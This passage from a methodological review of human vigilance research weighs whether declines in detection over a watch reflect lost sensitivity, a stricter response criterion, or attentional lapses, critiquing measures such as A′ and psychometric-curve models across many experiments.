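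Fraulini and colleagues also point to See and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found losses of sensitivity across many kinds of task. But scarce false alarms combined with growing caution push nearly every estimate of sensitivity downwards. Averaging 138 conditions doesn't remove this error, because averaging only cancels errors that go in different directions.

The pattern of losses is better evidence than their number. If scarce false alarms caused the losses, they should be largest at slow event rates, because a slow block contains fewer non-signals and gives people fewer chances to make a false alarm. For successive tasks with sensory stimuli, See and colleagues found the reverse, with almost no loss at slow rates and the largest losses at fast ones. Scarce false alarms do not readily explain this pattern, but the argument is not conclusive, because signals often make up a smaller share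 of the items at fast rates, which could make people stricter about reporting a signal.

Fraulini and colleagues also point out that low false-alarm rates distort measures of the criterion as well as d′. In the example with 190 non-signals, c rose by 0.2 when it should have risen by 0.4. They add that sensitivity can fall whether false alarms rise or fall, so the absence of a rise does not rule out a loss. Both points are correct, but neither is evidence that a loss occurred. When someone makes no false alarms, the data do not show whether sensitivity or the criterion changed. Thomson and colleagues were therefore not justified in concluding from such data that only the criterion had moved, and Fraulini and colleagues cannot use the same data as evidence of lost sensitivity.

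Fraulini and colleagues' most technical objection is that the word task had three kinds of item (ordinary words, lures and four-legged animals), while signal detection theory normally deals with two. They argue that people might have used one cutoff to separate ordinary words from lures and another to separate lures from animals, in which case no single measure would describe what they were doing.

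This objection seems overstated. People had only one decision to report, whether to respond. If each word gave them some evidence that it named a four-legged animal, a single cutoff would produce all their answers, and comparing hits with false alarms on lures would correctly measure the distance between the distributions of evidence for targets and lures. The objection is stronger if people judged in two steps, first whether the word named an animal and then whether the animal had four legs.

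Fraulini and colleagues add that the many ordinary words would still have drained the resources needed to tell signals from lures. If so, people should have become worse at telling them apart, but neither the original experiment nor the replication found that they did.

They also complain that Thomson and colleagues neglected expectancy theory and misread Craig's work on probability matching. They say Craig regarded matching as an unfortunate result of poor training rather than as typical of a watch. Even if they are right, expectancy theory explains why people adopt a stricter criterion, so it supports the criterion account more than the lost-sensitivity account.

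### A measure that falls when people become stricter

Many vigilance researchers had tried to avoid the problem of zero false alarms by using A′ instead of d′. Like d′, it needs only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but it works when either is 0% or 100%. It estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point, so 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means guessing. When hits are at least as common as false alarms, the formula is

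A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

Users of A′ often recommend it because it does not assume that evidence follows a normal curve. But *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles in which A′ fell as the criterion became either stricter or more lenient than neutral (c = 0), even though true sensitivity had not changed. This happened at every level of sensitivity they tested (d′ = 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5).

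A′ can fall when a watcher has only become stricter, even if false alarms are plentiful. A watcher who goes from 80% hits and 5% false alarms to 65% and 1.8% has become stricter while d′ has stayed at 2.49, but A′ falls from 0.93 to 0.90. It would fall even if the experimenter had a million non-signals and knew both rates exactly.

A drop of 0.03 is small, but so are the losses researchers have reported. In a 2020 experiment by Feltmate, Hurst and Klein, in which each person completed four half-hour sessions of an attention test, A′ fell from about 0.905 to 0.886. In an earlier study with a similar test, it fell from about 0.926 to 0.905. People also adopted a stricter criterion in both studies, and that alone could have lowered A′ by as much.

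McCarley and colleagues recommend another measure of area, Az, which they calculated after adding 0.5 to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. In their simulations, Az performed well when false alarms were scarce, both with this correction and when they estimated it with a hierarchical model, which pools data from everyone in the experiment so that one person's unusually low rate has less influence. For the watcher whose A′ dropped to 0.90, Az stays at 0.96.

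This comparison is slightly biased against A′ because McCarley and colleagues defined true sensitivity by d′, so measures based on normal curves were bound to do well. A correction also cannot supply missing information. Someone with no false alarms in either block gets the same corrected false-alarm rate both times, so a stricter criterion would slightly lower that person's Az. The hierarchical model helps because it uses other people's false alarms to estimate the missing rate.

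The fault in A′ also explains the experiment with four-legged animals better. A person with 5% false alarms and a high hit rate already has a strict criterion, and further caution lowers A′. With a false-alarm rate of 33%, as on the lures, most people are close to neutral, where A′ hardly changes. Someone with 80% hits and 33% false alarms has a c of −0.2 and could become stricter until c reached +0.2 with no net change in A′. Thomson and colleagues also found no loss of d′ with the lures, so their conclusion for that scoring does not depend on A′.

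### Displaced arrows

The task with rows of arrows that Luna and colleagues used to test resource control theory is closer to real monitoring than the task with words. In *The ANTI-Vea task*, Luna, Barttfeld and colleagues (2021) used it to repeat the comparison between the two ways of scoring, with results from 79 students in Argentina.

The signal was a middle arrow displaced up or down by 8 pixels. For 40 of the students, all the arrows varied slightly in position, so some ordinary rows happened to look more like a signal than others. For the other 39, a third of the ordinary rows were lures, with the middle arrow displaced by 4 pixels. The researchers calculated A′ from all the ordinary rows, and again from only those that people could most easily mistake for a signal.

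In the version without deliberate lures, the false-alarm rate was 4.7% on all ordinary rows and 8.3% on the confusing ones. In the version with lures, the rates were 7.4% and 19.5%. A′ fell over the session when the researchers included every ordinary row but not when they included only the confusing ones. In a statistical comparison, the result for the confusing rows alone was about 77 times more likely if sensitivity had stayed the same than if it had changed. People's criterion became stricter under both scorings.

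This design answers the objection about three kinds of item better than the word task does. In the version without lures, the researchers picked out the confusing rows afterwards by measuring how far the middle arrow was from its neighbors, so these rows were not a separate category that people could have learned to recognize.

Luna and colleagues were too quick to attribute the whole decline to the criterion. Hits fell, but false alarms did not change reliably on either scoring, even in the version where they began at about 22% on lures, and a stricter criterion should have lowered them. They reasoned that if false alarms did not rise, a change of criterion was the likelier cause, but false alarms also stay level when signals become harder to see and the criterion does not move. The decline in hits was small, which makes the experiment poorly suited to finding its cause, and in the version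 with lures the steady downward trend was not statistically reliable.

In a larger study, *Measuring attention and vigilance in the laboratory vs. online* (2020), Luna, Roca and colleagues collected data from 617 people, which were later used to test resource control theory. Sensitivity fell overall, but the loss appeared only among people who made almost no false alarms in the first block. Those who began with a relatively high false-alarm rate adopted a stricter criterion and showed no loss of sensitivity, whether they worked in a laboratory or online.

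Thomson and colleagues would predict this pattern, but splitting people by their false alarms in the first block can produce it by chance. Each block in this task has 48 ordinary rows. Someone with a constant false-alarm rate of 3% has almost a one-in-four chance of making none in the first block, and will average 1.4 in each later block. If they make none in the first block, they join the group with few false alarms and then appear to get worse at telling signals from non-signals. People who happen to make unusually many at first will tend to appear to improve, which could hide a real loss. Using A′ adds to the problem, because people with few false alarms tend to be stricter, and A′ falls faster for them as they become stricter still.

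A fairer test would classify people by half of the trials in the first block and use the other half as the baseline for measuring the change in sensitivity. Until someone does this, the split is a good reason to doubt the average loss among the 617 people, but it does not show that none of them lost sensitivity.

### Findings with enough false alarms

This criticism does not apply to some of the older evidence. Jane Mackworth and Taylor recorded plenty of false alarms in most of their conditions with the continuous clock, and d′ still fell. Forced-choice scores, which do not depend on a false-alarm rate, fell too. A shortage of false alarms can hide a decrease in them, but it cannot explain the increase in one of Mackworth's free-response groups from 1965.

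The evidence from her group with a steady false-alarm rate of 1.4% is less secure because each person made so few false alarms, but the totals still favor a loss of sensitivity. Seven watchers with that rate would together have made about nine false alarms in the last period, compared with about one if they had only adopted a stricter criterion.

Parasuraman's experiment with tones also withstands this objection, because he estimated d′ from confidence ratings. False alarms fell in all four groups, so they did not start at zero. Each 15-minute block contained about 210 non-signals at the slow rate and 420 at the fast rate, so scarce false alarms should have distorted d′ more in the slow groups. But d′ fell only in the fast successive group.

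His second experiment, with dimming lights, does less to rule out an effect of too few false alarms. People pressed a key when they noticed a signal, so d′ depended on a single hit rate and a single false-alarm rate. The difference between the successive and simultaneous tasks still needs an explanation, but false alarms may have been scarcer in one than in the other.

Confidence ratings also support some of the evidence against lost sensitivity, including Broadbent and Gregory's 1965 result with slow flashes. Together, the experiments with ratings agree with Parasuraman's taxonomy, and they do not depend on counting a few false alarms.

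It is much harder to say which of the 138 conditions in See and colleagues' meta-analysis reflect a real loss of sensitivity. Some used d′ and others A′, and the average effect does not show how many false alarms people made in each condition. *The vigilance decrement* recommends repeating this kind of analysis with methods that avoid false signs of lost sensitivity, and says it is unwarranted to rule out real losses in every kind of task. Both judgements seem right, but nobody can say how common real losses are until someone repeats the analysis.

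Newer experiments with short blocks have the same weakness. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute test split into ten blocks of 90 items. d′ fell by 1.09 times the standard deviation of the individual changes without feedback, and by 0.40 times with it. People who received feedback also became less strict over time than the others did. If false alarms were scarce, that difference in strictness could account for some of the difference in d′, because each block had fewer than 90 non-signals, so a single false alarm gave a rate above 1%.

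Even a large number of false alarms does not rule out lapses. If listeners stop attending for part of a block and rate those items at random, or always choose "certainly not a signal", those ratings are unrelated to the sounds at every cutoff. The ROC curve then moves closer to the diagonal, and d′ falls even though the listeners hear the tones as well as before. The criticism about false alarms therefore does not apply to Parasuraman's rating data, but lapses of attention could still explain his result.

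## What do models that separate lapses from judgement show?

An inattentive watcher misses even obvious signals, so experimenters can separate lapses from poor discrimination by varying signal strength. Since 2021, several studies have used this method to estimate lapses, guesses, sensitivity and the criterion from the same session. Most found that people adopt a stricter criterion and lapse more often as the watch goes on. The first study found clear evidence of lost sensitivity, but such evidence has been hard to find since.

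### Two rates and four unknowns

A session with one signal strength produces only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Gyles and colleagues point out that these two rates are too few to determine four quantities. A result of 65% hits and 5% false alarms could therefore come from either lapses or less distinct signals.

Each extra strength of signal adds another equation. The psychometric curve plots the probability of answering "signal" against the strength of the stimulus, x. If λ is the lapse rate and γ is the guess rate (g in the earlier formulas), the curve is

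P(yes | x) = λγ + (1 − λ)·Φ((x − τ)/σ)

The first term covers reports made during lapses, which do not depend on x. The second covers the rest of the time, when the watcher forms an impression of the stimulus and reports a signal if the impression exceeds a cutoff, τ. The impression equals x plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve into the proportion that lies below it.

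A stricter criterion raises τ and moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. Poorer sensitivity raises σ and flattens the slope. Lapses and guesses set the two ends. At the bottom, where stimuli are so weak that an attentive watcher never reports them, the only reports are guesses made during lapses, so the curve levels off at λγ. At the top, where an attentive watcher reports every stimulus, it levels off at 1 − λ(1 − γ). The distance between the two ends is 1 − λ. If a curve runs from 1% to 81%, the watcher lapsed on 20% of the items and answered "signal" to 5% of those.

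The table applies the formula to the watcher from the earlier examples, with non-signals at a strength of 0 and the usual signals at 2.49. The last column is for signals twice as strong as usual.

| What has changed since the start | τ | σ | Non-signals reported | Usual signals reported | Strong signals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.64 | 1 | 5% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Stricter criterion | 2.10 | 1 | 1.8% | 65% | 99.8% |
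| Signals less distinct | 2.01 | 1.22 | 5% | 65% | 99.2% |
| Absent for 20% of items, pressing on 5% of them | 1.64 | 1 | 5% | 65% | 81% |

The last two watchers are identical on non-signals and usual signals, but 18 percentage points apart on strong ones. (The cutoff rises in the third row because τ is in units of stimulus strength, and a watcher with noisier impressions needs a higher cutoff to keep false alarms at 5%.)

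The method needs a lot of data, but signals are rare, the experimenter has to divide them among several strengths, and the blocks have to be short enough to catch an early decline. McCarley and Yamani (2020) explain in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* that each person gives too few answers to fit a curve. They therefore pooled everyone's data in a hierarchical model, so the results describe groups much better than they describe any one watcher.

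### Judging a gap

Their experiment, published in full as *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021), had 99 young adults watch pairs of dots for 20 minutes and judge whether the gap between the dots, which varied from pair to pair, was wider than a set value. Psychometric curves for the first and last four minutes showed all three changes over the session: a stricter criterion, more lapses and poorer sensitivity.

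This was important support for the sensitivity account. The slope of the curve depends on answers to gaps of many sizes, so a shortage of false alarms is less of a problem for the slope than for d′. Because the model included lapses, they should not have been mistaken for poor discrimination.

But the evidence for lost sensitivity was weaker in the next experiment. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) repeated the gap task online with 129 people. They found "decisive" evidence of more lapses, "strong" evidence of a stricter criterion and only "anecdotal" evidence of lost sensitivity. These are conventional labels for Bayes factors, which measure how many times as probable the data are under one hypothesis as under another. A factor of up to 3 is anecdotal, 10 to 30 is strong, and above 100 is decisive.

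Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, used the gap task in two further online experiments, with 102 and 192 people, and this time also estimated the guess rate. Between the first and last four minutes, people adopted a stricter criterion, lapsed more often and were less likely to answer "signal" during a lapse, all with decisive evidence. The guess rate may have fallen because people learned that signals were uncommon and used that knowledge even when answering during a lapse.

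The data did not strongly favour either a change or no change in sensitivity. A modest loss is therefore still possible, so the two experiments are weaker evidence against McCarley and Yamani's finding than they might seem. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

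### A remembered gap

People in the gap task have to remember how wide the standard gap is. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, suspected that this explained the loss of sensitivity McCarley and Yamani had found. They fitted curves to existing data from 553 people who had done the task with rows of arrows. The criterion and the lapse rate changed during the session, but sensitivity did not.

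According to *The vigilance decrement*, the data came from the large comparison of laboratory and online testing in which A′ had fallen. Lapses are another possible explanation for that fall, besides scarce false alarms and the flaw in A′, because people who lapse more often also score lower on A′.

In the arrows task, the neighbouring arrows show where the middle one should be, so people don't have to remember a standard. Román-Caballero and colleagues proposed that in the gap task, the memory of the standard becomes less exact over time, while people continue to see the dots just as well. Parasuraman would have classified the gap task as successive and the arrows task as simultaneous, so the two results fit the taxonomy. They also fit the view in his thesis that the quality of remembered information limits performance in successive tasks.

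However, the two tasks differ in their displays, their responses and how much else people had to do, and any of these differences could be responsible. A fading memory may also shift the curve instead of flattening it. If the remembered gap varies from moment to moment, the cutoff varies with it and the slope becomes flatter. But if people gradually come to remember the gap as wider than it was, the whole curve moves to the right, which appears in the model as a stricter criterion. Some of the apparent caution in these studies could therefore be a memory error.

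### Averaging numbers

If an inexact memory of the standard hurts performance, people should do better with a standard they can put into words. Gyles and colleagues designed a numeric monitoring task with such a standard. People imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw a new column of four three-digit numbers, and they pressed the space bar if the numbers as a set suggested malicious activity. The numbers were around 490 for normal activity and around 510 for malicious activity, both with a standard deviation of 20. The instructions gave 500 as the rough dividing line. A fifth of the columns were signals.

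Anyone who looked at only one number could reach a d′ of at most 1, because the two averages are one standard deviation apart. Averaging all four numbers halves the random variation and raises the limit to 2. The difficulty of estimating an average quickly, rather than eyesight, limited performance, because the numbers were easy to read. The experimenters knew the true average of every column, so they could use it as the stimulus strength and use σ to measure the error in people's estimates.

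They analysed 180 people and compared the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch.

| | First four minutes | Last four minutes | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate | 5% | 7% | 28 for a change |
| Guess rate during lapses | 70% | 56% | 3 for a change |
| Error in estimating the average (σ) | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6 for a change |
| Cutoff | 498.6 | 498.6 | 9 against a change |

People therefore lapsed slightly more often but judged slightly better when they were attending. If people averaged all four numbers, the smaller error would have raised d′ from about 1.51 to 1.56. The evidence for this improvement is fragile, because the improvement almost disappeared when Gyles and colleagues compared the first six minutes with the last six, but there was no sign that judgement got worse.

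Hits and false alarms each fell by only about one percentage point, which is too little to count as a decrement. Gyles and colleagues calculated that better estimates alone would have raised hits by 1.0 point, while the changes in lapses and guesses alone would have lowered them by 1.4. The evidence for a change can therefore be strong even when the change is too small to notice at work.

The steady cutoff is more surprising, because half of the columns in practice were signals, so people should have begun the watch expecting too many and become stricter as they learned. Gyles and colleagues suggest that people kept the same cutoff because they could remember it as a number and did not have to learn where to put it. The instructions had also warned them that signals would become less frequent, but they do not seem to have acted on this. With about 76% hits and 30% false alarms, they made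 nearly two reports for every signal throughout the watch. Under Craig's probability matching, this ratio should fall towards 1.

Gyles and colleagues may have affected their estimates by excluding the 20 of their 200 volunteers whose d′ was below 0.25 in at least one block. They wanted to remove people who had misunderstood the task, but the rule would also remove anyone who started well and then gave up, and those are the people with the steepest decline.

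The second detail is that each press counted as an answer to whatever column was on the screen. People took about 0.8 seconds on average, but in the model a press that took more than 1.5 seconds would look like a miss on one column and a random answer to the next. Late presses might explain the high guess rate, which implies that people press the key in more than half of their lapses. That is odd when only a fifth of the columns are signals and doing nothing is easier. The guess rate also rests on little evidence, since a lapse rate of 5% means a person lapses on only about eight of the 160 columns shown in four minutes.

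Another preprint, *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, did find a clear fall in detections, using a similar model for the analysis. People saw a single marker and judged whether its position came from a narrow or a wide spread around the middle of the screen. An attentive watcher needs a cutoff on each side of the middle and reports a signal when the marker lies outside these cutoffs. The model attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, more lapses and a change in guessing, although sensitivity was also free to vary. The pattern from the gap task also appears in this sensory task, which requires a different kind of decision.

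### An experiment designed to find a loss

Fast presentation, a remembered standard and a poor image should all make lost sensitivity more likely. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, tested 356 people on a new version of the gap task that combined all three. A pair of small markers appeared every 1.5 seconds against moving visual noise, and people had to report the occasional pair that was further apart than a set distance.

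The task was a nearly ideal test of the sensitivity account because it was fast, successive and sensory, the combination with the largest predicted losses of sensitivity in See and colleagues' meta-analysis. The visual noise should have made it even harder.

The researchers compared versions of the model that let each parameter change during the watch with versions that held it constant. They found decisive evidence that people became stricter, lapsed more often and guessed "signal" less often, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The data from the 2023 gap experiments had been inconclusive about sensitivity.

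The result is a serious problem for the taxonomy and for resource depletion theory, because the researchers chose the conditions that supporters of the sensitivity account had identified as the most damaging to sensitivity. It does not refute Parasuraman, since it is only one more exception after the jumping clock. But if sensitivity can hold steady under these conditions, supporters need to explain what else a task must have before sensitivity falls.

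It also weakens the memory explanation for McCarley and Yamani's result. Both experiments required people to remember a separation, so a fading memory should have flattened the curve in both.

In the preprint, the researchers reanalysed data from a study that had reported poorer sensitivity and concluded that the apparent loss came from a misspecified model, one with the wrong form for the data. The study was probably McCarley and Yamani's, since theirs is the curve-fitting experiment that found a clear loss. If so, the best modern evidence for lost sensitivity in this kind of task no longer holds.

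The watcher in the last row of the first table shows how a wrong model can produce an apparent loss of sensitivity. This watcher is absent for a fifth of the items and misses 19% of the strong signals. A model without lapses can fit so many misses only with a flatter curve. Calculated from the strong signals alone, d′ drops by about half, from 4.97 to 2.52, although the watcher still discriminates well when attending.

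Leaving out guesses causes a subtler error. If a model does not allow for presses during a lapse, it has to count presses at very weak stimuli as errors of judgement, which flattens the bottom of the curve. Sensitivity will then seem to fall if such presses become more common over the watch, and a real loss may be hidden if they become rarer. The first gap studies estimated lapses but no separate guess rate, so this error might have contributed to the sensitivity loss reported in 2021. However, when Gyles and colleagues set the guess rate to zero in the numeric task, their other results hardly changed.

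Supporters of the sensitivity account can reasonably object that the moving noise in the preprint's display could hide a loss of sensitivity. The slope of the curve depends on the total noise in the judgement, σ, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the display's noise and the watcher's own. If the display's noise were twice as large as the watcher's perceptual noise, a 20% rise in perceptual noise during the watch would raise σ by only about 4%. Heavy visual noise may make a task more demanding, but it can also hide the loss of sensitivity that the extra demand causes. How much it hid here depends on how strong it was compared with the watchers' own noise.

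A Bayes factor compares no change with losses of the sizes that are plausible under the rival model. A "decisive" result in favour of no change can therefore rule out losses of those sizes and still be compatible with a very small one.

### Judging how long a picture lasts

With curve-fitting, researchers infer lapses from missed signals that should have been obvious. They can also look for lapses by asking for an answer to every item, so that answers are missing when a person stops responding. In ordinary vigilance tasks, a missing answer counts as "no signal", whether or not the person judged the item.

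A laboratory in Santa Barbara used both kinds of response in a task where people watch a stream of pictures. Most pictures stay on screen for a standard time, and the signal is a picture that stays a little longer. The laboratory recommended this task in *Beyond detection rate* because detections decline within about three minutes, so experimenters can produce the decrement several times in one session.

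In the 2025 experiment, Skinner and colleagues showed ordinary pictures for 800 milliseconds and signals for 1,200, and people were meant to press only for the signals. As the session went on, they became stricter and d′ fell. The decline occurred whether signals made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the pictures.

Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, asked people to judge whether each picture was shown for a short time (1,640 milliseconds) or a long time (2,040 milliseconds). A tenth of the pictures were long. Hits and false alarms both fell over time, and the criterion, c, rose by about 0.07 per block of roughly five minutes. People also left more pictures unanswered as time passed, but these omissions did not cause the change in the criterion. The estimated change in sensitivity, d′, was −0.02 per block, with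 a standard error of 0.02, which is compatible with no loss or with a loss of up to about 0.06 per block.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments differed in more than the kind of response, so comparing them can't establish that d′ fell in 2025 because the researchers had counted silent lapses as "no". The 2026 experiment was much slower, at about 36 pictures a minute instead of about 70. The difference to detect was 400 milliseconds both times, but this was half the standard duration in 2025 and only a quarter of it in 2026. To show that the kind of response mattered, the laboratory would have to run both versions with the same durations.

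Counting omissions also misses some lapses. Nine pictures in ten were short, so someone who pressed "short" out of habit would leave no omissions and be right 90% of the time. Such answers reduce both hits and false alarms, which can look like caution. But they should also lower d′, and for a watcher with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, they lower it by more than they raise c. In the 2026 experiment, c rose three times as much as d′ fell, so habitual answers are unlikely to explain all of the change unless people were missing about half of the signals from the start.

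### What the parameters can hide

An experiment needs very strong signals to estimate the lapse rate well. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts an error as a lapse only if it would remain however strong the stimulus became. Errors on the easiest items tested are not necessarily lapses, because the watcher may have poor sensitivity or the items may not be easy enough. An experimenter who used only the usual signals from the first table would have had to guess the top of the curve from its assumed shape.

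The shape of the curve can suggest lapses where there were none. Some people lean towards one answer or the other depending on what has just happened, so their cutoff keeps moving. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that averaging over these changes can produce a curve that approaches its ends very slowly. A standard fit then treats the remaining errors as lapses, although the person used the evidence every time.

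Watchers probably behave this way if, as expectancy theory holds, they adjust to how often signals have come. Some of the apparent growth in lapses could therefore come from a criterion that has become less steady. Researchers could check by fitting one curve to the items that follow a reported signal and another to the rest. If the ends of the two curves differ, some of the supposed lapses depend on the watcher's recent history.

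A single cause can also change several parameters. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models people who gather more information when correct answers earn a larger reward. It simulates their responses as the reward rises in steps to eight times its initial value, then fits ordinary psychometric curves to the results. Higher rewards made the curves steeper and reduced the lapse rates at both ends, while the midpoint hardly moved.

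If that model is right, a watcher who gradually cares less about the task should show a flatter curve and more lapses. Falling motivation could then account for two of McCarley and Yamani's three changes. But it fits the later preprint less well, because lapses increased there while the slope stayed the same. People in that experiment seem to have stopped judging some items while judging the rest as well as before.

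Another limitation is that the sessions were short. McCarley and Yamani's lasted 20 minutes and the numeric task 12, compared with two hours on Mackworth's clock. Short sessions cover the period when detections usually fall fastest, but they cannot show whether people begin to lose sensitivity after an hour. They also miss any loss in the first few minutes, because the baseline includes those minutes.

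Signals were also much more common than in most monitoring work, making up a fifth of the items in the numeric task and the gap experiments of 2023, compared with about one in a hundred on the clock. Common signals make it easier to fit a curve, but they give people more to do and less reason to become cautious. Gyles and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment on pairs of digits in which at most 2% of items were signals and hits fell by about 35 percentage points between two six-minute blocks. The tasks differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the size of the decline, and perhaps the share due to each cause, could be quite different when signals are rare.

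The evidence on successive tasks comes mostly from judgements of a gap between two dots. Only a direct comparison of successive and simultaneous tasks can show whether memory makes the difference. Curley and Morris made this comparison with 24 people in *Modeling Short-term Fatigue Decrements in the Successive/Simultaneous Discrimination Task*. Each person watched pairs of lines for about 45 minutes on two days. In the simultaneous task, people compared the two lines with each other, and in the successive task they compared both with a remembered length.

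Accuracy fell from 91% in the first quarter of the session to 89% afterwards, with no reliable difference between the tasks. A computer model in which brief interruptions of thought became more frequent with time fitted both sets of results better than one with no effect of time, but Curley and Morris did not test it against a model in which sensitivity fell. The study had so few people, and the decline was so small, that it could have missed a real difference between the tasks. Signals were even more frequent than in the gap experiments, making up about a quarter of the pairs in the successive task and half in the simultaneous one.

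Parasuraman's fast successive task with tones remains the most important task to test in this way. An experimenter could keep his 45-minute session and rate of two signals a minute but vary how much louder the signals were than the other tones. Each 15-minute block would contain only about 30 signals, or six at each of five loudness levels, so the experiment would need hundreds of listeners. It would show whether people in his original study became less able to hear the difference or had lapses of attention.

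## Are watchers overloaded or disengaged?

Fitted curves can show that people lapse more often as a watch goes on, but not why. The work may wear them out, as resource depletion theory holds, or it may stop holding their interest, as in mindlessness theory. Resource control theory falls between the two. According to it, watchers have the same capacity throughout but gradually lose the control needed to keep it on the task. To choose among the three theories, psychologists have made watches harder, duller or better paid, or interrupted them, and measured how the decline in performance changed.

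| Change to the watch | Resource depletion | Mindlessness | Resource control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Steeper decline | Shallower decline, if the difficulty holds people's interest | Steeper if less capacity is left over for stray thoughts, shallower if the difficulty holds people's interest |
| Duller, but no easier | No change | Steeper decline | Steeper decline |
| Better rewarded | No improvement, or a faster decline | Shallower decline | Shallower decline, if the reward helps people keep control |
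| Interrupted | Complete rest helps most, and another task helps only if it uses different capacities | Anything that breaks the routine helps | Anything that restores control helps |

The last column is the least definite. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, resource control theory attributes the loss of control to people adopting less effortful strategies as they adjust to how rare signals are. They find this explanation rather abstract. The theory can accommodate either result of making a task harder, so changing the difficulty alone is a poor test of it.

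### Hard work on a dull display

A watcher who has withdrawn effort should not find the work demanding. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested this with 64 students who spent 50 minutes playing quality inspectors in an electronics factory. The students saw twenty pictures of parts a minute, each for a fifth of a second. Each picture showed a large green dot between two small ones. The small dots were equally far from the large one except in the one part in twenty that was damaged, where one of them was further away.

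Half of the students did the standard version of the task, pressing a key for damaged parts. The others pressed for good parts and held back for damaged ones, as in the SART. This was supposed to lull them into routine. The two groups started at almost the same level of detection. Detections then fell in both groups, but more steeply in the standard version, whereas mindlessness theory would predict the opposite.

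Sixteen people in each group then rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100. The averages were almost identical and lay towards the top of the scale. The other sixteen in each group answered a stress questionnaire before and after the watch, and both versions left them similarly distressed. Their worry about how well they were doing also rose, on average from 0.20 standard deviations below the norm for a large British sample to 0.56 above it. Grier and colleagues concluded that watchers are making an effort, and that detections fall because effortful attention has limits.

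Feeling strained does not show that capacity ran out. Keeping one's mind on something boring is unpleasant even with plenty of capacity left, and resource control theory also implies that holding back stray thoughts takes effort. The students rated their workload only once, at the end, so the ratings cannot show whether it rose as detections fell. To check that the scales could detect an easy task, Grier and colleagues had another 64 students sort cards by suit in time with a metronome. These students reported a much lower workload, but they sorted for only four minutes, so the difference may be due as much to the length of the watch as to the work of watching.

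Part of the stress questionnaire supports the rival theory. One of its three main scores, task engagement, combines energy, motivation and concentration. After the watch, engagement was below the norm in both versions and lower than among the card sorters. Grier and colleagues treat this as a sign of stress, but we would also expect low scores from people who had disengaged, and a person can be distressed by a task and have stopped concentrating on it.

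The false alarms are also difficult to interpret. Students wrongly rejected 3.0% of good parts in the standard version and 15.8% in the reversed version. Neither rate changed reliably over time. Grier and colleagues suggest that having to hold back on some parts made it harder to start a press on others. They doubt that tired fingers were the cause, because nobody complained of them afterwards. But the students had nearly three seconds to press, so they may have missed almost one good part in six because they were not attending. A student who did nothing when a damaged part appeared received credit for detecting it, so the scoring would have hidden such lapses. If all the missed presses were lapses, this credit would have made the fall in detections look about a sixth smaller than it was.

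Grier and colleagues also did not report d′, so their results do not link strain to poorer discrimination. Parasuraman's taxonomy does not predict a loss of sensitivity here, because the parts came slowly and everything needed for the comparison was on display.

Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2005) made another argument against mindlessness in *Signal regularity and the mindlessness model of vigilance*. Watchers in both versions picked up subtle patterns in the timing of signals and formed expectations that improved performance in the standard version but worsened it in the reversed one. Somebody who was not attending at all could hardly have learned the patterns, but such learning may not need full attention. In the editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) cite a 2025 study by Simor and colleagues that linked mind-wandering to better learning of hidden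 patterns.

### Thoughts about something else

If attention drifts from the display, people should report more unrelated thoughts as their performance declines. Helton and Warm (2008), in *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, had 176 people watch for signals that were either easy or hard to notice. This difference affected both overall performance and how fast it declined. People who afterwards reported more unrelated thoughts performed worse overall, but their performance did not decline faster. Helton and Warm took both results as support for resource theory.

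Neither result is decisive. Faint signals may take more capacity to detect, but conspicuous ones can also draw back wandering attention. A single report at the end cannot show when the thoughts occurred. A person whose mind wandered from start to finish would report many unrelated thoughts and do badly, but would not get worse over time.

Asking during the task avoids this problem. In *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance*, Zanesco and colleagues (2024) repeatedly interrupted 730 people across two studies to ask where their attention was. People whose minds wandered increasingly often during the task also tended to have the largest declines in performance.

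Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues found the same result in 310 students who did a ten-minute SART online (*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, 2025). The students rated their attention 15 times, from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task). From the first third of the test to the last, the average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, while sensitivity (A′) fell from 0.82 to 0.77. The two changes correlated at −0.48.

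That figure is doubtful because each third of the test contained only five of the digits on which students had to hold back, which made the change in any one student's A′ very noisy. The published estimates even include a negative variance for these changes, which is impossible, and the correlation of −0.48 seems to depend on ignoring that variance's minus sign. Mind-wandering also grew along with variability in response times, and that correlation, 0.38, does not have this problem. The direction of cause is still uncertain, since students who noticed they were doing badly may have given up and begun to think about other things.

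Students who said afterwards that they had been motivated or interested showed a smaller rise in mind-wandering, but not a reliably smaller fall in A′. The study does not show that increasing people's motivation protects performance, although Lupiáñez and colleagues cite it as evidence for this. It did not manipulate motivation, and students who had managed to concentrate may have remembered the test as more interesting.

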